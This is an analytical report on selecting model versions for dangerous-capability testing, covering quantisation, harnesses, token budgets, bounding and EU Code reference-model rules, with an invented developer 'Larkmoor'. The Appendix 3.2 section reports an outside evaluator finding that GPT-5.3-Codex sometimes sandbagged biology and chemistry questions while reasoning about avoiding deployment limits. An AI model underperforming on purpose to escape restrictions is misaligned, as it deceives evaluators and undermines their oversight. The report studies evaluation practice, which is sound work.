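Quantisation did not consistently lower the scores. The 8-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3.8 have equal totals in the last row, but the 8-bit version did better on the four hardest tasks (8 of 12 runs succeeded, against 4) and worse on the six easier ones (13 of 18, against 17). Either difference could be chance, but the researchers read records of the runs and found likely causes. The 8-bit version wrote text almost twice as fast, and at least two of its extra successes would have exceeded the two-hour limit at the 16-bit version's speed. On one easier task, it failed some runs because it started programs without setting a time limit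 and they froze.

Larger studies outside security also find that quantisation changes the final score little. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) made ten comparisons of 16-bit and 4-bit agents on general tasks and found no clear change in any of them. In seven, it ruled out a change of more than 7.5 points, which is a wide margin for a model close to a danger threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found no statistically significant loss in coding accuracy at 4 bits, but one model tried to use its tool about half as often under one method of quantisation.

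Quantisation slightly lowers scores on knowledge tests. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), 8-bit versions of two small security models lost less than one point on average. The 4-bit versions lost about three to four points on average, and more than nine on one test. The researchers used a basic quantisation method, and better ones may lose less. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 10–15% of their accuracy on realistic applications but only 1–3% on tool use.

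The security studies used models small enough for a single graphics processor. It is not known whether a model of Lark's size would lose as little capability when quantised, though a short test on the quantised version could show this.

### Tools and test software

A harness is the software that runs a test. It passes the task to the model, carries out the model's commands and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

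ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations, so the model does not have to work out the game again. The gap between the two harnesses' scores was largest at the "low" reasoning setting, where Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter.

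ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning, not dangerous capabilities. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, so a 37-point gap there does not predict one of the same size on a cyberattack. But a long attack also requires a model to remember what it has found out, so an evaluator whose harness discards that information might well underrate the model.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same two features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra make the effect more credible.

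Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate one model's lead over another. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

A search found no equally clean comparison of two harnesses on a cyber or biology test. The closest cyber evidence comes from giving models extra information rather than different software. Zhuo and colleagues gave models published solutions as hints, with the hidden text removed. They had found solutions for only 23% of their 658 exercises, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate across the full set rose from 36.2% to 46.4%. A model with web search might find such material itself, but only for problems that someone has solved publicly. If Larkmoor tests Lark offline and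 then releases it with search, the test results may be too low.

### Computation at the time of use

A model that can use more tokens on a task can reason for longer, check its work and recover from mistakes. AISI measures the effect with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the limit on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its time horizon estimate for the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have suggested that none could.

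An attacker could afford these budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit, an average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

Even 50 million tokens may be too few to measure the most a model can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs each, and all ten were still improving at that limit. Newer models also tended to gain more from large budgets. If Larkmoor tested a new model with the budget that was enough for last year's, it could miss much of the improvement.

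The benefit of extra computation differs greatly between subjects. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, ten times the usual budget added almost 12 points on average. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, hundreds of times the usual budget added 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Biology tests could benefit a lot or a little, depending on the task. A model answering questions from memory has little to check, but one using software to design a molecule may get feedback it can learn from.

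The gain from a larger token budget also depends on the starting budget. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 0.3 points on a software-engineering test when they raised the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens, because most of the benefit had come at smaller budgets. Evaluators can therefore infer little from a flat result at one budget about a test that starts from a much smaller one.

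Lark Mini is cheaper to run than Lark, so an attacker with a fixed amount of money could give it more tokens or more attempts. This could make the weaker model more useful for some attacks, so Larkmoor would need to compare the two at equal cost as well as at equal token limits.

The table lists the six kinds of change. The largest effects were measured on different tests and are not on a common scale.

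| Change | Usual direction | Largest effect found | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint | Up overall, sometimes down on single tasks | 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 completed network attacks | Weak: ten runs each, and the difference could be chance |
| Specialist fine-tuning | Up in the specialist field | 22.0% to 33.4% on average across cyber exercises | Moderate for cyber, from small models; no biology comparison found |
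| Distillation | Student rises towards the teacher and occasionally passes it | 58.0% to 72.7% on a cyber test; under 1% to about 55% in mathematics | Moderate for cyber; results vary with student size and task; no biology comparison found |
| Quantisation | Little change at 8 bits, sometimes a small loss at 4 bits | Loss of over 9 points on one cyber knowledge test; 10–15% on realistic general applications | Moderate for small models; the cyberattack comparison had only ten tasks; no biology comparison found |
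| Tools and test software | Up with better memory, tools or information | 17.5% to 98.0% on a reasoning test at the same reasoning setting | Strong for that reasoning test; limited for dangerous capabilities |
| Computation at the time of use | Up, especially where the model can check its work | Cyber time horizon from about 2 to 14 hours | Strong for cyber; mixed in other subjects |

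## Choosing which versions to test

Larkmoor cannot test every version with every set of tools and token budget. Developers usually shorten the list by *bounding*. They test the version they expect to be most capable, with the fewest safeguards and the best elicitation a real attacker could manage, and treat the result as an upper limit for the weaker versions. Carmakers do something similar when they test the worst-case vehicle in a range.

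### How an upper limit works

Suppose the strongest version of Lark completes a simulated attack in 6 of 20 attempts. To conclude that Lark Mini would do no better, Larkmoor needs three premises:

- It can rank its versions from most to least capable.
- The ranking holds in every risk domain, so the version that is best at hacking is also best at biology.
- Its elicitation was adequate, so an attacker could not get much more out of the strongest version than the testers did.

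If the ranking differs between domains, Larkmoor can still use the method but must find the strongest version in each domain separately. To allow for chance, it should also set the limit at about 54% rather than 30%, because six successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 54%.

An upper limit is most useful when it is low. If the strongest version cannot do a dangerous task, Larkmoor can clear the whole family on that task. If the strongest version can do it, Larkmoor has learned little about Mini, which might be equally dangerous or might be harmless. Larkmoor then has to either give Mini the safeguards that the strongest version needs or test Mini separately.

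A developer can also use its conclusions about a weaker model to decide how to treat a stronger one. Anthropic had already treated Claude Sonnet 4.6 as able to help people make known biological weapons. Since Opus 5 was broadly more capable, the company applied matching protections to it without determining whether it had crossed the threshold.

### When the ranking depends on the test

Anthropic used bounding to decide how thoroughly to test Opus 5 for chemical and biological risks. It judged Claude Mythos 5 the stronger model, so it ran only automated tests on Opus 5. It skipped sessions in which experts probe the model for dangerous help, and trials that compare people working with and without the model. Anthropic had similarly written that neither Opus 4.8 in May nor Sonnet 5 in June advanced its capability frontier.

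The automated results for Opus 5 did not clearly support the ranking. It scored 0.59 on a virology test with images, against 0.56 for Mythos 5. It matched or beat Mythos 5 under every condition at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble correctly. It fell slightly behind on most measures of an RNA design task when both models could learn from eight earlier attempts. The two were almost level on Anthropic's index of general capability, at 162.1 and 161.3, with widely overlapping error ranges.

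Anthropic relied instead on a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. One of its runs delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up on the hardest requirement, and another delivered nothing.

This is weak evidence for skipping the human trials. There were only three runs, and both Opus 5 runs used an early snapshot. Poor elicitation may also partly explain the failure, because a user who set firm deadlines or limited the checking might get much better results. The experiment is relevant to the long, open-ended research that a novel weapon would require, but less so to known weapons, where a novice mainly needs reliable answers to narrower questions.

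The ranking was clearer in cybersecurity. Anthropic used ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Over the same number of attempts, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99, Opus 4.8 produced two and Sonnet 5 produced none. Mythos 5's score is a reasonable upper limit for the other three on this test, but a developer could not have predicted Sonnet 5's zero from it.

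Mythos 5 and Opus 5 each led on three of six automated AI research tasks. A developer that ranks its models once, by general ability, can therefore pick the wrong one to test for a particular risk.

### Does GPT-5.3-Codex show a specialist overtaking?

The ranking is most likely to fail when one version has special training. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, looks like an example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the company's first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level for models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It performed about as well in biology as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It passed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attack scenarios, compared with 47% for the general model GPT-5.2 Thinking.

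The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 47% corresponds to seven passes in 15 scenarios, and OpenAI lists no result for GPT-5.2 Thinking on four of them. On the 11 scenarios with results for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts.

Tests by the security firm Irregular, which OpenAI reports in the same card, point the other way:

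| Irregular's test category | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

These scores do not establish the ranking either, because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in different test software from GPT-5.2 Thinking. Irregular also found that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the longer scenarios in another test, CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the "High" rating as conservative. OpenAI says it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

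GPT-5.3-Codex is also not a narrow specialist, since OpenAI says it combines the coding skill of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. The card compares it with older models, not with a general model of its own generation. The card therefore does not show that a specialised version was more capable than its general counterpart.

GPT-5.2-Codex is a closer match, since OpenAI describes it as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for coding, with significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities. But it passed only one more of the 11 shared network scenarios than GPT-5.2 Thinking, and it scored lower in all three of Irregular's categories. GPT-6 Cyber is the better example if OpenAI's claims about it are right.

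OpenAI still had good reason to test its coding models separately. It rated both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex below "High" after evaluating each. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the score on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI would have greatly underestimated the later model's score if it had treated GPT-5's result as an upper limit.

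A wrong ranking can also weaken a safeguard. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sends high-risk requests to GPT-5.2 because that model is less capable at cybersecurity than GPT-5.3-Codex. If GPT-5.2 is just as good at some attacks, sending requests there reduces risk less than OpenAI intends, unless GPT-5.2 refuses more often.

### The strongest version may not exist yet

A former OpenAI researcher argues in the 2025 post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers should build specialised versions just to test them. For example, a company would train a copy of its model to be as good as possible at designing biological weapons, to learn how capable an attacker could make the model. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and public reports gave limited evidence that it was doing so.

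A reader of the post replied that the most capable version of a model does not exist on release day, because other people later fine-tune it and build better software around it. If Larkmoor wants its upper limit to cover customers' fine-tunes, it has to make a comparably strong fine-tune itself. Otherwise it should restrict its claim to the versions it has.

Building such a version is expensive and creates something worth stealing. The reason to build one is strongest when outsiders can fine-tune the model, because they could make the same version without the developer's security. If nobody outside the company can train the model, the main remaining threat is theft of the weights.

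### What the EU Code requires of the tests

Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for elicitation, evaluators' access and tests of safeguards. These standards apply to the full risk assessment that a provider carries out before release. At other times during a model's life, Samwald and colleagues allow lighter checks, such as automated tests, that need not meet them.

Under Appendix 3.2, Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and at least match what likely misusers could do. If Larkmoor's scenario involves a well-funded group that could fine-tune Lark, testing Lark with good prompts alone would not be enough.

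Elicitation must also match the model's expected use. This includes product integrations that the company has planned or only considered, and known uses of similar models that it cannot rule out for its own model. If Larkmoor is thinking about connecting the assistant to a code environment next spring, its testers should give the assistant one now.

Appendix 3.2 also requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, told OpenAI that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned explicitly about avoiding limits on its deployment.

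Evaluators can check whether a model held back by reading what it wrote during the tests. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says it sampled 1,000 test records from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only one, then had another Claude model grade them for refusals, deliberate errors and low helpfulness. This can catch a model that reasons openly about holding back, but may miss one that shows no sign of it in its writing.

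Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The phrase "if it exists" leaves it unclear whether a company without such a version must make one. In practice it may have to, because a competent attacker could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, and the company's elicitation must match that attacker's.

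Teams also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that lower the scores. If a test ends early or contains hidden refusals, its upper bound on the model's capability will be too low.

**Safeguards (Appendix 3.3).** The more a company relies on its safeguards to call a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test them. Samwald and colleagues mention fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The company must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got past them, and whether they are likely to become less effective.

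A capability limit cannot replace these tests. Testing the helpful-only version shows how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, but not how often they fail. To measure that, Larkmoor has to attack the versions it releases. The version with the weakest safeguards may also not be the most capable one. Lark Mini is less capable than Lark, but if its refusals are weaker, it could give more useful help to an attacker with little skill at jailbreaking.

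### Which versions developers tested

By default, Anthropic tested the final snapshot of Opus 5 with its safeguards on, but it made several exceptions. It ran the automated biology tests on multiple snapshots and a helpful-only version, and published the highest score from each test. It tested AI research ability on an earlier snapshot that it judged representative of the final model. For ExploitBench, it switched off the safety measures that ordinary users face.

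Taking the highest score is a sensible way to set an upper limit. When results are noisy, the best of several scores will usually be somewhat too high, which is the safer error here. The highest score is less suitable for ranking models, since a model tested at more snapshots has more chances of a lucky score. It may also come from a version that no customer can use.

For its biology questions on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI instead counts a refusal as a successful answer when it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. This matters because GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a safe partial answer on 30% of the questions in one biology test, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so on 8.3%. The method gives a cautious upper limit on the model's ability to answer separate questions. It works less well for a long attack, where a refusal at the third step hides what the model would have done at the tenth.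 OpenAI gave Irregular and Apollo a near-final version that it described as representative.

The evidence for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is older. A Future of Life Institute comparison covers models from 2025, but a company's practice can change with each release, so the comparison is weak evidence about their 2026 models.

| Developer and model | Checkpoints tested | Testing without refusals | Was the released version tested? |
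|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 (2026) | Several for biology; an earlier one for AI research | Helpful-only version for biology | Yes, by default |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Near-final version for outside testers | Refusals counted as successes in threshold decisions | OpenAI reports its own results for the released model; outside tests used a near-final version |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Not stated in the comparison | Not stated | Not stated |
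| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Not stated; no methods disclosed for weapons tests | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Final version | Not stated | Yes, for the final round |

"Not stated" leaves open whether the company ran the test, but an outsider cannot check an upper limit without knowing which version produced it.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report both what a model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguarded version resists misuse. Each combination of results calls for a different response:

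| | Safeguarded version reliably refuses | Safeguarded version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Release is probably safe, even with open weights | Release may be safe, but the developer should fix the safeguards before it builds a stronger model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | Restricted API access may be safe; the developer must protect the weights and be very careful with fine-tuning access | The developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release |

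Readers need capability scores to tell which row applies and refusal rates to tell which column applies, so they can't place a model in the table if its developer publishes only one.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024 and a set of chemistry questions. GPT-4o and o1 looked equally capable, both answering about 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But when the researchers rewrote questions as open requests for dangerous information, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with only 10–15%, so the two models needed different responses.

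The case study is only an illustration. It used 39 dangerous requests, and the researchers estimated capability from the released models because they had no access to versions without safeguards. The conclusion also depended on the limit they chose for scores on the multiple-choice test. With a limit of 60%, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while with a limit of 80%, all four models might have been suitable for release.

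Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows the same contrast. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but described Fable 5's cybersecurity filters as effective at detecting cyber use. How well the filters work matters for deciding whether to allow public access. The assessment without safeguards is needed to decide how strongly to guard the weights, because a thief could run the model without the filters.

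One objection to measuring both capability and refusals is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If the model cannot do the dangerous task, its refusals hardly matter, and if it reliably refuses, its hidden ability may not matter either. Bowen and colleagues reply that both results help with planning. Their reply is more convincing for capability than for refusals. Safeguards sometimes fail, so a developer that relies on them needs to know what would happen when they do. But if a model cannot do the task, its refusal rate is mainly a hint about the next model, which will be trained differently.

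The extra tests also take time and money. Larkmoor can save both by not running the same test twice. It could run an expensive biology trial once, on the version without refusals, and then spend a few days trying to break the released version's safeguards. A second full trial with the safeguards on would add little if the model refused to help.

The security objection is more serious. Bowen and colleagues accept that a company might have to make a helpful-only version solely for the report, which would give it another dangerous model to protect. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack. They also warn that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its filters may learn how to bypass those filters, and that this knowledge could leak.

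Evaluators do not need the weights to test a helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving them access through a controlled interface, with activity logs and accounts that switch off automatically. These measures take staff time, but the developer needs many of them anyway if its own employees use the model. Bowen and colleagues would let a company limit what its report reveals by publishing only whether the model crossed each threshold and giving the details to a government institute. Security concerns therefore justify restricting access and publishing less detail, but they do not justify leaving the capability untested.

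### Choosing for Larkmoor

Larkmoor begins with inexpensive automated tests of four candidates. One is a version it makes only for testing, by fine-tuning Lark helpful-only on a few hundred successful attack runs. It gives Lark Mini the same amount of money per task as the others, so Mini gets more tokens, and counts Mini's refusals as successes. The results are invented:

| Candidate | Biology questions correct | Simulated attacks completed (of 20) |
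|---|---|---|
| Lark helpful-only | 58% | 9 |
| Lark for security, all filters off | 61% | 10 |
| Lark helpful-only, fine-tuned on attacks | 55% | 14 |
| Lark Mini | 44% | 6 |

Larkmoor chooses the attack-trained version for the full cybersecurity tests. That version's score should be an upper limit for the assistant, the security edition, Mini and most customer fine-tunes. A customer fine-tune could still score higher if it were trained on much more or better attack data.

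Lark for security has the highest biology score, but its remaining refusal training would probably make it refuse much of a long practical trial. Larkmoor therefore uses Lark helpful-only for the full tests and adds a margin to account for the three-point difference in scores. Two versions are enough for the full capability tests, although Larkmoor needed the smaller tests to choose them.

Tests of these two versions don't measure what a customer could achieve by fine-tuning Lark on specialist biology data. Larkmoor could make and test a biology-trained version, or block such data from its fine-tuning service and test whether the block works. It must also test the safeguards of the assistant, the security edition and Mini separately, since the first two have different filters and Mini has different weights.

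Wren needs its own capability tests. It was trained with a tenth of the computation used for Lark and is probably weaker, so Lark's scores may well be an upper limit for it. But if Lark is acceptable only because of its filters and restricted access, that limit is too high to show that Wren is acceptable, because anyone can download Wren and run it without those protections. Larkmoor could skip some tests if it can show that Wren is no more dangerous than a suitable reference model, but Lark's results would not help assess versions of Wren that outsiders have trained further.

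## Relying on the results of a related model

Larkmoor has to test Wren separately from Lark, but it may not need to do a full assessment. Appendix 2 of the EU Code lets a signatory do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model, the Code's term for an earlier model whose risk is already acceptable. The signatory compares the two models separately for each risk, so a new model can qualify on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

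### What can serve as a reference model

Samwald and colleagues set three requirements for a reference model:

- It has been through a full risk assessment that found the risk acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report, in which the signatory explains that assessment. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication is exempt from this requirement.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
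- The signatory has no other reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable.

The Code presumes that a signatory knows enough about its own models. For another company's model, the presumption applies only if the signatory has everything it would need to carry out a full assessment itself, including the weights. Downloading an open-weight model may not be enough, because its developer may not have published how it trained the model.

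Suppose Larkmoor released an earlier open-weight model, Finch, in March 2025. Finch is a better reference for Wren than Lark is, since Lark may be acceptable only because of filters that Wren lacks.

### What the new model has to show

Wren is similarly safe or safer than Finch for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- After working through how Wren could cause harm, Larkmoor foresees no materially different scenario from those for Finch.
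- Wren's scores on relevant, light-weight benchmarks are all no higher than Finch's, "within a negligible margin of error". Larkmoor may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
- Larkmoor knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

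If Wren could interpret photographs of laboratory equipment and Finch could not, equal scores on text questions would not be enough, because a novice could now send photographs when asking for help with a failing experiment. Although the benchmarks are light-weight, they must be at least state of the art, and Larkmoor must run them under the Code's ordinary rules for model evaluations, including its elicitation standards.

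Signatories must also build in a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model. This margin makes it harder to justify relying on the reference model's results, while the negligible margin of error makes it easier. Larkmoor can satisfy both by setting a threshold below which a rise in score is too small to matter, then requiring good evidence that the true rise is below it.

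### What the route excuses

| Duty | What the signatory can skip for a qualifying model |
|---|---|
| Testing by independent outsiders before release | The external evaluation for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards |
| Updated Model Report every six months, for a signatory's most capable models | The six-monthly update, if the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified |
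| Published summaries | The summary of the Model Report, and also of the company's safety framework if all its models qualify |

The Code does not specify whether a model must qualify for every risk before its developer can skip the published summary. The safer reading is that it must, since a summary covers all the risks together.

The signatory still has to give the AI Office a Model Report that explains how both models meet the criteria. It must also update the report whenever something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. But if the signatory publishes no summary, outsiders may be unable to check the comparison, or even to find out that the signatory made one.

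It is less clear how far a signatory can cut its own tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would let a company run lighter tests to confirm that the new model stays within established bounds. The company would still fully assess any risk for which the model did not qualify for lighter tests. The Code contains no explicit exemption for internal tests, but it mentions "reduced" parts of an assessment, so METR's approach is plausible. However, METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with the Code.

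### When the reference model loses its status

If an incident or a better test showed that Finch's risk was not acceptable after all, Larkmoor would have six months to find another reference model for Wren or complete all the work it had skipped. If the new evidence showed that Wren's own risk was unacceptable, Larkmoor could not rely on this six-month period and would have to act under the Code's other rules, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model.

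The Code does not expressly forbid a chain of comparisons, in which a model that qualified against one reference becomes the reference for the next model. Small rises could then add up. If each of five successive models scored one point above the one before, and Larkmoor called each rise negligible, the fifth would be five points above the only model that had been fully assessed. Larkmoor can avoid this by comparing every new model with the fully assessed one.

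### Older models that never had a full assessment

The Code came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission. Finch was already on the market by then, so it can serve as a reference without a full assessment. This rule gives developers a starting point without making them reassess every old product. The rule also has some evidence behind it, because months of public use may have exposed problems that tests missed.

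A lack of known attacks using a reference model is weak evidence that it poses no risk of rare catastrophes, and people may not yet have learned to get the most out of it. Its release date also doesn't limit how capable it can be. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and METR lists it among the models whose developers took precautions because those models might have been able to help non-experts make biological weapons. If Claude Opus 4 was acceptable only because of its safeguards, a new model would need safeguards that work at least as well.

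Larkmoor should run Finch and Wren with the same up-to-date tools and token limits, since Finch's published scores from 2025 may be too low for a fair comparison. Better tools might raise both models' scores by the same amount, so Wren would still score no higher than Finch even if both were now dangerous. Larkmoor should therefore also check whether Finch's new scores give it reason to doubt that Finch is safe.

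The exemption will matter less and less for the most capable models, which now far surpass those of early 2025. It could remain useful for years for smaller models such as Wren.

### How the margin decides the result

Two equally capable models rarely get the same score, because scores vary randomly between runs. On a single benchmark, a new model that is as capable as the reference has a roughly even chance of scoring at or below it. On ten independent benchmarks, the chance that it does so every time is about (1/2)^10, or one in a thousand. Without a margin, the benchmark condition would therefore reject nearly every new model that is only as capable as the reference.

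The result therefore depends on how large a margin counts as negligible, which the Code doesn't specify. Suppose each of the ten benchmarks has 200 tasks and both models can truly solve 60% of them. The new model would pass all ten less than 1% of the time with a margin of one point, and about a fifth of the time with a margin of five points. It would need a margin of about 11 points to pass 90% of the time, but with that margin, a model that was truly five points better on every benchmark would also pass more than a third of the time.

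A single benchmark of this size also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If Finch solves 60% of 200 tasks and Wren solves 63% of another 200, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6.5 to +12.5 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but the models may not be equal, since the data are also compatible with Wren being 12 points better. If "not significant" counted as "within a negligible margin", a developer could make its model more likely to qualify by running fewer tasks.

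A sounder method is to choose the largest acceptable rise before testing and then see whether the results rule out anything larger. Suppose Larkmoor chooses five points and both models truly score 60%. It wants an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point rise, and no more than a 5% chance of wrongly doing so if the rise is real. The number of independent tasks it needs for each model is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.05² ≈ 1,190

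The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on wrongly passing a model, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing an equal one. The second bracket measures how much the difference between the two scores varies by chance, and 0.05 is the chosen margin. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the required number of tasks.

Many tests of dangerous capabilities are far smaller than this. For example, ExploitBench has 41 software flaws. With 41 independent tasks, one attempt at each and the same assumptions, Larkmoor could reliably rule out only a rise of about 27 points. Repeated attempts would measure the models' performance on those 41 flaws more precisely, but would reveal less about their performance on others.

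### Using the same tasks for both models

Larkmoor needs fewer tasks to compare the two models if it gives both the same ones. Some tasks are easy and some are hard, so the models will often succeed or fail together. Luck in the choice of those tasks affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference between them. The uncertainty in the difference comes only from tasks that one model solves and the other fails.

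In the formula, the share of tasks on which the models disagree replaces the second bracket, which was 0.48. Larkmoor needs about 495 tasks if the models disagree on 20% of them, and about 250 if they disagree on 10%. The saving will probably be largest for closely related versions, which tend to fail on the same tasks.

Larkmoor tests Finch and Wren in this way, having set a limit of five points in advance. The results are invented:

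| Benchmark | Finch | Wren | Tasks on which they disagree | Largest rise compatible with the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, 600 tasks | 60% | 61% | 108 | 3.8 points |
| Biology, 200 tasks | 60% | 63% | 40 | 8.2 points |

The last column is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. Wren meets the benchmark condition for cybersecurity but not for biology, even though its cybersecurity score was slightly higher than Finch's. Larkmoor could add biology tasks, but if Wren is truly three points better than Finch, Larkmoor would need about 3,100 tasks to have a good chance of ruling out a five-point rise. Larkmoor would probably do better to accept that Wren does not qualify for biology and arrange the external evaluation.

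Adding benchmarks makes it harder for the new model to pass overall, because it has to pass every one. If an equally capable model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent benchmarks, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Larkmoor should therefore choose a few large, relevant benchmarks, and it should do so before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could leave out the ones on which Wren's score had risen.

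Good statistics cannot make up for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. METR notes that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm, so Larkmoor would have to explain why a five-point difference on a particular test is immaterial. A tie also means little if both models score close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that an older test of whether models produce forbidden content is too close to saturation to show small changes.

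Quick benchmarks may also end before a difference appears. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, describes two tests of turning software flaws into attacks, in which Opus 5 started out strong with a two-hour budget but fell behind Mythos 5 at six hours. If Opus 5, the newer model, had instead pulled ahead after two hours, a short test would have missed a real increase in risk.

### How developers have reused results

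OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on results from related models under their own safety policies. Their system cards do not show how a company would apply Appendix 2, but the appendix's conditions are still useful for judging the two companies' reasoning.

GPT-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses more parallel computation for each answer. OpenAI called gpt-5-thinking's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro's and did not repeat those tests on Pro. It did test Pro on biology as well, because the extra computation could raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the "High" threshold.

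In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Mahajan and a co-author criticised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They had noticed the gap after accidentally running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro scored considerably higher than they expected.

A reader replied that GPT-5.4 Pro probably has the same weights as the ordinary model, with added software that produces several lines of reasoning and selects the best. On this view, if OpenAI has shown that the ordinary model is safe even when attackers build their own software around it, OpenAI's software adds no new danger. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post to say that Pro was probably not a separate model, but kept their recommendations. They argued that users get the whole system, and that outsiders could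 not tell whether Pro should have had its own biology tests or whether OpenAI had run some privately.

The reader's argument holds only if OpenAI tested the ordinary model with about as much computation as Pro uses. The biology exception for GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI did not want to rely on the ordinary version's results so close to a threshold. Pro could also fail the Code's benchmark condition despite having the same weights as the ordinary model, because the condition depends on scores.

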